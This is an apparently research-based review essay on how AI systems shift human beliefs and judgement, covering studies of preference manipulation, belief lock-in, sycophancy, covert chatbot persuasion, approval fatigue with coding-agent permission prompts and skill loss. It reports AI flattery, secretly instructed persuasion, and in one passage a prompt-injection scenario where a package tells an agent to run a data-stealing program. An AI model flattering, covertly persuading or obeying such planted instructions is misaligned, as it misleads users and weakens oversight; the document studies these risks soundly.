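| Those the person would have had without the system | People can still change their minds in their own way | Nobody can observe them directly, and the system gives up on helping people improve on them |
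| The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | The system cannot gain by changing people | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, with no planning ahead | The system cannot carry out long campaigns of influence | It still chooses clickbait, which pays at once and loses trust later, and it is less capable |
| An ideal set that somebody specifies | It works well if the choice is right | Somebody has to make that choice for other people |
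| All of them, so that the system acts only in ways that every possible version of the person would accept over inaction | No version of the person ends up worse off | The versions may agree on nothing, as in Bob's case, where the system could only do nothing |

We cannot find the right answer from the mathematics alone. Bob's numbers would also fit a story in which he hates exercise and an app talks him into running. The first run scores −100, every later one scores +100, and he would now be sorry to stop. Many people would say the app helped him. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling their own example, and conclude that a person's scores may not contain enough information to separate good influence from bad.

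They are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. That is some comfort, but companies, unlike most friends, often profit from what people come to want.

### Locking in a population's beliefs

Bob's system influences only one man, but a chatbot learns from millions of people and talks to all of them, so it can also carry beliefs from one user to another. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could lead a whole population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change.

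They attribute the problem to double counting. Suppose 100 people are estimating the length of a bridge. Each makes her own measurements and reports her belief to an AI system, which pools the reports and tells everyone the result. She treats the result as independent evidence, although it already includes her own report. She becomes more confident and reports her updated belief, which the system pools again. Old measurements gain weight each round, while new ones always enter with the same weight, so the errors in the early measurements never average out.

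Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight that the AI system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's. Each trip around the feedback loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group has no chance of reaching the truth, and in simulations it became confident in a false value every time. With 100 people, the factor exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

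This condition seems easy to meet only because the weight the system gives each person doesn't depend on how many people there are. If the system instead gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), as it would if it took an average, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the system's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as groups grow. They also acknowledge that fact-checking, and knowledge that AI systems gain from sources other than people, work in the opposite direction.

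A less abstract test used a small language model to play both 100 users, with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that pooled those opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up near one extreme. But the simulated users were told how far to trust the authority, and they had no outside evidence to correct it. The simulation illustrates how lock-in might happen but gives little idea of how likely it is.

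Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches to a newer model version that they could examine. Over the whole year, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety declined after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

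The hypothesis predicts declines like these, but so do other explanations. A new version might change what people ask for because it has different abilities or a different style, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the declines occur. People may also converge when they learn something true, so less variety does not necessarily mean more error.

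### Belief amplification in a single conversation

A feedback loop between a user and a chatbot can run without retraining, because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a loop might harm people with mental health problems. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce a delusion.

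Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues may be plotting against him. Like most people, he gives extra weight to evidence that supports what he already believes. The chatbot tends to agree with its users, partly because the people who rated its answers during training preferred agreement. Its reply makes the suspicion sound reasonable and reads like the view of a well-informed outsider. He writes back with more conviction, and the next reply supports the suspicion more strongly. If he has withdrawn from other people, nobody else is there to contradict him. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber".

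The formula from the button example gives a rough idea of why some users might be at much greater risk than others. Here ε is the product of two responses, the user's to the chatbot and the chatbot's to the user. If the user takes up 60% of the suspicion that the chatbot expresses and the chatbot mirrors 80% of his, ε is 0.48, and his suspicion settles at about 1.9 times its original strength. If he takes up 95%, it settles at about 4.2 times. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same chatbot could affect most people mildly and a few severely. Those few might include people with psychosis, who are prone to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

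Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is informative about how a chatbot responds to a suspicious user, but much less so about people, since no people took part. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania, though such cases can't establish whether the chatbot caused the illness or the illness drew the patient to the chatbot. The researchers call much of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the process is. (The next section turns to experiments with human participants.)

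### Why freezing present values also fails

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models how trying to prevent harmful influence by holding AI systems to people's current values could go wrong. In the model, the values that help people live together change as circumstances change. Each person adapts at a rate w and has an assistant that has learned her past values. The assistant updates its estimate of her values at a rate λ and pulls her towards that estimate with strength α.

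If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person's values lag behind by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the model's usual settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, someone without an assistant is 20 time steps behind. An assistant with α = 0.1 doubles the lag to 40, and one with α = 0.5 raises it to 120.

However, the gap between the person and her assistant is v/λ, or 10 steps, in every case. If she judges the assistant by how well it understands her, the one that leaves her 120 steps behind will seem as good as the one that leaves her 40 behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant makes the trap harder to escape, because she then underestimates even the 10-step gap.

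The delay can spread to society as a whole, since norms also depend on what people value. In the model, if norms follow people's values as quickly as people follow norms, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressures on it. Assistants with α = 0.1 reduce this from half to a third.

Philosophers have objected to freezing values on other grounds. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what a person cares about in ways she could not have foreseen, so an assistant that held her to her current values might keep her from having those experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should choose by weighing the values of her past, present and future selves. A system that learns only from her history gives her future selves no weight. The objection is even stronger for societies, because an AI system that served the prevailing values of an eighteenth-century slave port would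 have helped to preserve slavery.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its influence on a person's values when they no longer suit her circumstances, and increases it again once she has adapted. In their simulations, this works best if the assistant also updates its picture of her more quickly. But the assistant needs some way to tell which values suit the circumstances, and the researchers assume that circumstances push people in the right direction. They acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish harmful drift from adaptation, and that keeping old values might protect people when, for example, respect for human rights is eroding. In that situation, an adaptive assistant would reduce its influence and so weaken this protection.

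It may help to consider how a preference changed as well as what it changed to. Alice might return to fast food because her health has recovered, or because her assistant soothed her worries to keep her satisfied. Her final preference is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on her earlier or later wishes can't distinguish them. She could say in advance which kinds of influence she would accept, such as accurate medical information but not reassurance designed to please her. Carroll and colleagues list their model's inability to express such wishes directly as a limitation. Following these wishes would still give the earlier Alice some authority over the later one, but only over the assistant's methods, and she would remain free to change her mind about the food.

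## Experiments on whether AI shifts people's judgement

How much a feedback loop can change people depends on how much they adopt from the AI system. Modellers have to assume this amount, but experiments can measure it, and the results differ widely. A biased AI model changed how people read faces over a few hundred quick trials, while a chatbot that argued covertly about a policy for eight weeks moved opinion by about 1 percentage point.

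### A bias that passes from people to a model and on to other people

Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested 1,401 people in a series of experiments, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the central experiment, they tracked a small bias as it passed from people to an AI model and then to new people.

Fifty people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. That rate fell from 57% in the first block of trials to 52% afterwards, so people were largely correcting the bias themselves.

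Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on the 5,000 answers. The model answered "more sad" for 65% of 300 new sets, though again only half of them were sadder. When they trained the same model on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate, so the bias came from the human data.

Only 63% of the human answers were correct, and a model trained on such noisy answers can match more of them by exaggerating their bias. Suppose a model could learn nothing from the faces, only that people say "sad" 53% of the time. It would agree with people on 53% of the sets if it always answered "sad", but on only 50.2% (0.53² + 0.47²) if it answered "sad" at random 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training a model on random answers with the same tilt toward "sad", and it called every set sad. When they added the tilt to correct answers instead, the model's bias stayed at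 3 percentage points.

Next, fifty new people judged sets alone and showed no overall bias, with 49.9% "more sad" answers. They then did 300 trials in which they answered, saw the model's answer and could change their own. When the model disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. They also learned the model's bias and applied it in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that set. The share of "more sad" first answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block.

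For comparison, another fifty people studied the original answers, as the model had, and then judged new sets. They said "more sad" 55% of the time, reproducing the bias without enlarging it much. Glickman and Sharot showed these fifty people's answers to other participants. In two extra versions of the experiment, Glickman and Sharot misled participants about whether the answers came from a person or a machine.

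| Who gave the answers | What participants believed | Participants' own "more sad" answers, first to last block | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | AI model | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI model | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI model | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average, with no clear trend | 11% |

Whether people switched depended mostly on the label, but their own later judgement depended on both the label and the content. Participants who saw the same human answers picked up a bias if they thought a machine had produced them, and no detectable bias if they knew that people had. The participants in the bottom row saw a bias of only 5 points, compared with 15 from the model, so their result doesn't show that people are immune to one another's biases.

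### Learning accuracy the same way

In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one that overstated the percentage by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors. They gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

With the biased algorithm, participants' estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In a longer follow-up with that algorithm alone, the bias averaged 5 points. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a longer follow-up they improved by 3.6 points. People seem to learn good and bad judgement from a machine in much the same way, so evidence that AI has changed someone's judgement is little help in judging whether the change is harmful.

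Participants also misjudged how much each algorithm had influenced them. They thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although on a common scale the two had shifted their estimates equally. They rated the biased algorithm about as influential as the one that made random errors. This is good evidence that people underestimate a biased algorithm's influence on them, though it doesn't show that participants were wholly unaware of it.

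The tasks with faces and dots were artificial, so Glickman and Sharot also ran an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these images for a second and a half at a time, and chose again. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% afterwards. A control group who looked at abstract patterns barely changed their choices.

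### Advice that flatters

Unlike the face model, which gave the same answer whoever was asking, chatbots often adapt to the user. Their makers worry about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In one case that The Decoder recounts, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. In the most popular human reply, a reader explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

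Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how such replies affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants in both experiments then rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how much they agreed that they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

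In the imagined disputes, people who read the flattering reply rated themselves 2.0 points more in the right and were 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the real disputes, the differences were 1.0 and 0.5 points. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the system more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They called the flattering system "objective" about as often as others called the critical one objective. Cheng and colleagues' results are evidence that training on users' ratings could reward flattery.

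The comparison is the weak point because the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and they included no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot. The differences could therefore come from flattery making people self-righteous, criticism making them contrite, or both. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, which the researchers chose for their ambiguity, so some of the people the critical chatbot persuaded to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

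*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one, and found milder effects. In its study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

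In their main experiment, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered group came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), but spent as much time with other people as before and were no less intellectually humble.

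The change in whom participants wanted to ask for advice appeared early and lasted, but did not clearly grow. Their sense that the chatbot understood them did grow, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbot styles, 55% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. So the experiments are stronger evidence that people like flattery and return to it than that it steadily corrupts their judgement.

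Flattering advice may bring people with opposite views closer together, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study of 1,500 people across 30 decision settings. They suggest that people use the information in the advice and on average allow for its flattery, though the flattery still affects them at the margin. An invented example shows how flattering advice can narrow a gap. Two investors want to put 80% and 20% of their savings into shares, and a chatbot that leans towards each investor's view recommends 65% and 35%. If both move halfway towards their advice, they end at 72.5% and 27.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 45.

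### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers told people what to discuss or judge. In ordinary use, people talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. To see how much influence remains in that setting, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the service for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

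For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

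The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread). The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the proposal had been a ballot measure, these shifts would have been equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points of the vote. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

The 21 points do not necessarily represent harm. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Someone who changes her mind after hearing good reasons may have learned something. But the chatbot would have argued the other side just as readily if she had started with the opposite view, which is less reassuring.

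The covert result makes it much harder to believe that a company could instruct a chatbot to favour a policy and win its users over in a few months without their noticing. Even if every eight weeks added another 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total after a year would be about 0.22, less than the effect of one open conversation. Users also partly noticed the persuasion. Their ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" them rose by 0.13 standard deviations, almost four times the shift in their opinions, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it.

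However, people were exposed to less persuasion than "eight weeks" suggests. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. On average, each person in the group had 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The weekly surveys showed no growing effect, but their margin of error was about as large as the final effect, so they could easily have missed slow growth.

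Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world. That counts against large effects, but a shift of 1 point would be hard to detect in any election result, even though Velez and colleagues note that it could decide a close one.

### Why the results differ

To be persuaded, people must both receive a message and accept it, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) also separates these two steps. The distinction helps break down the tenfold gap between covert and open argument. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07. Failure to receive the message therefore explains a factor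 of about two, which leaves a factor of five among people who received it.

Brevity probably explains part of the rest, since a passing remark can carry less information. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat champion debaters largely by supplying more information, and that coached experts could match the AI once it had to write at human speed and length.

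Time probably explains some of the difference too. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, whereas a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.10 among people who had talked about a suitable topic within a day of that survey, and 0.06 among those who had done so within a week. This is only weak evidence that the effect fades, because people chose what to discuss.

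The strength of people's prior views cannot explain this gap, because the covert and open arguments concerned the same issue and the researchers drew both groups at random from the same pool. It may explain some of the contrast with the face experiment. People have no prior opinion about whether twelve faces seen for half a second are sad, but they do have views on basic income, even if Velez and colleagues chose that issue because those views tend to be weak. Within their experiment, however, the covert effect was no smaller among people with stronger views. Velez and colleagues expect views to shift less on more polarised issues, which they did not test.

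The studies differed even more in the feedback people received. In the face task, participants saw the model's answer after each of their own 300 answers, so it worked like a teacher's mark, but they never saw the correct answer. Users of the covert chatbot got an occasional remark and no verdict on their opinions. Work with an AI agent has elements of both. A developer sees the agent's proposals all day, as in the face task, but occasionally learns from a crash that one was wrong. Such corrections might prevent the kind of learning that Glickman and Sharot found if they arrive quickly, but perhaps not if they arrive months late.

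Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against its users, whereas theories of mutual influence, such as the "single-person echo chamber", concern systems that agree with them. Their small result is therefore only weak evidence against those theories. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is closer to a test. Its researchers instructed an AI system to strengthen some people's political views and weaken other people's. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, and the study found no sign of strengthening. Political echo chambers may be harder to create than the theories suggest, at least among ordinary participants in a few conversations. People in the early stages of psychosis might respond quite differently.

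### Persistence, organisations and retraining

Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the biases they induced last. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not check whether anybody apologised. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small.

A pilot provides some evidence on persistence. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly set up either to praise social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The praise moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, by which time the effect was no longer statistically significant. The loss of confidence in political beliefs lasted up to 21 days. These figures describe what happens after the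 influence stops. In a job where people use the same AI system every day, even a small effect could persist because daily use keeps renewing it.

The experiments also studied people one at a time, without colleagues or deadlines. This could make them underestimate drift at work, where both can entrench lax habits, as in the imaginary software team. It could equally make them overestimate it, because a colleague may object or an auditor may ask why the approvals have doubled. Random assignment of individuals cannot settle the matter. Researchers would have to assign whole teams to different AI systems or rules and follow them for months. (Experiments on reviewers' attention measure a different effect, how thoroughly people check AI output.)

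None of these researchers retrained an AI system on answers from the people it had changed. Glickman and Sharot call their result a feedback loop, but they tested only one round, in which a model learned from fifty people and then influenced another fifty. The first group's answers had a bias of 3.1 points, the model's had 15.3, and the second group acquired a bias of 6.4 on average. If each further round also doubled people's bias, it would soon reach its limit. But the second model would learn from different data, which might be less noisy and so lead it to exaggerate less, and people given a rest from the model might correct themselves as the first fifty did. Researchers could test this by retraining the model on each new group's answers for five or six rounds and comparing the results with a chain made up only of people.

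## Experiments on checking, fatigue and skill

A developer with sound judgement will still approve a dangerous command if she doesn't read it. In experiments on checking, researchers show people an error and count how many catch it. The results are easier to interpret than shifts in opinion, because there is usually a right answer.

### Vigilance and complacency before AI agents

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective attention goes back to this work. Mackworth's watchers had no machine to detect the jumps for them, so trust in a machine cannot explain why they missed them.

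In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that people become complacent about automation when they have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot who is flying by hand while an automatic system monitors the engines will look at the engine gauges less often than one who has nothing else to do.

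Neither expertise nor simple practice removed the effect. It makes sense that practice did not help, since practice with a machine that rarely fails mostly gives people more evidence that it is reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice too much weight, which leads people to overlook problems the machine has not flagged and to act on wrong advice. It affected teams as well as individuals.

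The word "complacency" also suggests blame that an experiment may not justify. Someone who seldom looks at a reliable gauge will miss some of its rare failures even if she divides her attention sensibly. Researchers need a standard for how often she should have looked before they can call her complacent.

### When a better AI leads to less effort

If people check a machine less because it is reliable, a better machine could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, using 181 professional recruiters, before chatbots became widespread. Each recruiter judged 44 applicants for a software job on their mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could tell which judgments were right.

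He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters who had a system knew how accurate it was. All of them practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 75% system spent longer on each application than those with the 85% system, followed the advice less often and judged applicants somewhat more accurately. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not on a count of correct decisions. The recruiters with the weaker system may therefore have been better at knowing when they were right, without being right much more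 often.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a recruiter weighs the effort of investigating an application against the chance that the AI is wrong. In a simplified version, investigating always gives the right answer, but she dislikes the effort as much as a 20% chance of a mistake. With the 75% accurate system, accepting the advice carries a 25% chance of error, so she investigates every application and makes no mistakes. With the 85% accurate system, the chance is only 15%, so she accepts the advice and gets 15% of the applications wrong. Her decisions are worse, but she is better off because the effort she saves matters more to her than the mistakes.

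Further improvement would reduce her mistakes again, and a perfect system would eliminate them. So in the model, better AI can make decisions worse only around the point where people stop investigating. Real recruiters also make mistakes when they investigate, so they lose less by not investigating.

The more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% accurate system but worse with the 85% accurate and perfect ones. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that they were more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is often wrong but does harm when it is always right.

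### A dangerous command among the permission prompts

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had only applications to judge, whereas users of a coding agent approve its actions during other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

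Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a program called a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions instead of asking the user. The classifier is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

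| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping human approval alongside the automated check would have stopped few additional commands in this experiment. Together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have blocked about 16 (13.6% of 116). The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

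The testers also did worse over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise, at least for a classifier.

### How far to trust the comparison

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% that Anthropic found compares different people, and it could have happened without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose half the testers are careful and have a 29% chance of blocking a dangerous command at any point in the session, while the other half are hasty and have a 5% chance. Early in the sessions both kinds are present, and the average is 17%. If the hasty testers get through many more prompts, almost everyone who reaches the fiftieth will be hasty, and the average will be about 5%.

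Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the command's position. Even randomising it would not fully solve the problem if some sessions were longer than others, because only people who reach the fiftieth prompt can see a command planted after it. Researchers would need to give everyone the same number of prompts and choose the position at random.

The overall rate of 13.6% doesn't depend on the position in this way, but it may understate how careful people are in real work, because the testers had no stake in the code. A tester who noticed a command to delete a folder might have approved it because the folder belonged to a test, and the experiment would have counted that as a miss. Researchers could have distinguished testers who missed the command from those who noticed it but didn't care by asking them afterwards what they had approved.

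*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) provides independent evidence that responsibility matters, from six experiments with 1,370 participants on the use of AI output in service work. People with little accountability for monitoring the output were more likely to neglect checking it and to accept errors, and complex tasks and heavy workloads made this worse. A developer who would have to explain a deleted database to her employer might therefore read more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than people working alone.

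Still, these doubts would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. For people to match the automated check, 794 of the 910 testers who approved the command, or 87%, would have had to block it in their own projects. It is easy to believe that some of them would, but hard to believe that nearly nine in ten would, especially since real users approve 97% of permission prompts. (The next section examines such usage records.)

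The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked, and a useless check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this experiment. Each session also had only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to several. A tester who caught one early might read later prompts more carefully.

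Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It reported the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. There it also said that fewer interruptions let the agent work for longer, and that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't justify rejecting the numbers, but it would be good for another organisation to repeat the experiment with commands it chooses itself.

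Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not make them safe. But he notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection. He imagines a third-party software package with instructions to fetch some model files before running its tests, using a program that secretly sends away the user's data. The experiment planted only clearly dangerous commands, so it provides little evidence of how well people or the check would handle a routine-looking command like this one.

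### Fatigue or learned trust

If individual testers did become less careful, there are at least two possible reasons. Approval fatigue would lower their attention with each decision, whatever the agent's record. Learned trust would lower it because the earlier prompts had been harmless. The imaginary developer stopped after 40 clean checks because of trust, not tiredness, and a tester who had approved 50 harmless commands might stop reading for the same reason. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the number of prompts and the length of the agent's clean record grew together.

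Dell'Acqua's results suggest that trust in the AI affected people's effort more than fatigue did, at least over a single hour. His recruiters worked faster in the second half of the task while their accuracy hardly changed, and their effort depended on how good they were told the AI was. But they were paid for accuracy and had no other work competing for their attention, so they may have been less prone to fatigue than someone trying to finish a program.

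A better experiment would vary fatigue and trust separately. Participants would first approve 50 harmless prompts from an agent. Researchers would then give a random half of them a break and, independently, switch a random half to a new agent with no track record. A dangerous command would follow soon afterwards. The break should restore attention without affecting trust, and the new agent should reset trust without giving any rest. If only fatigue or only trust were the cause, and the rates matched those in Anthropic's experiment, the results would look roughly like this.

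| Before the dangerous command | Share blocked if fatigue is the cause | Share blocked if learned trust is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, no break | 5% | 5% |
| Same agent, after a break | 17% | 5% |
| New agent, no break | 5% | 17% |
| New agent, after a break | 17% | 17% |

An experiment with slightly more than 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 17%, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The whole experiment would need fewer than half as many people as Anthropic hired. If a break or a new agent reversed only half of the fall from 17% to 5%, each group would need about 320 people.

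The real results would probably be less clear, because people may carry their trust from one agent to the next, particularly if the prompts look the same, and a break may give them time to reconsider how they work. Researchers could test trust more directly by varying the agent's record. One group would see several obvious but harmless mistakes among the first 50 prompts, and the other would see none. If the first group blocked more dangerous commands, fatigue alone could not explain the difference, because both groups would have made the same number of decisions.

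The answer has practical consequences, since rest breaks would do little for people who have stopped reading because they trust the agent. (A later section covers workers' own reports of exhaustion.)

### Learning a skill with AI help

Careful reading also does little to help someone who can't recognise a bad command. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied how AI assistance affects learning a new programming skill. They recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, ready-made Python code for running several tasks at once. All had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

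According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, but with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which was not statistically significant. But the assistant did help people finish. Four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with it completed both.

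The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned this by getting stuck. The median developer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of that group's errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. People need debugging skills to review code written by an agent.

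Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of the developers by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
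| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two at first, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly more than the developers who had no AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%, so the whole gap between the AI and no-AI groups came from roughly half of the AI group. The people who repeatedly asked for fixes took the longest and learned the least, so effort alone did not explain the difference. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

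The four people who started by asking the AI questions and ended by handing it all the writing showed practice drift on a small scale, in about twenty minutes. They did badly on the quiz largely because they had learned none of the concepts in the second program.

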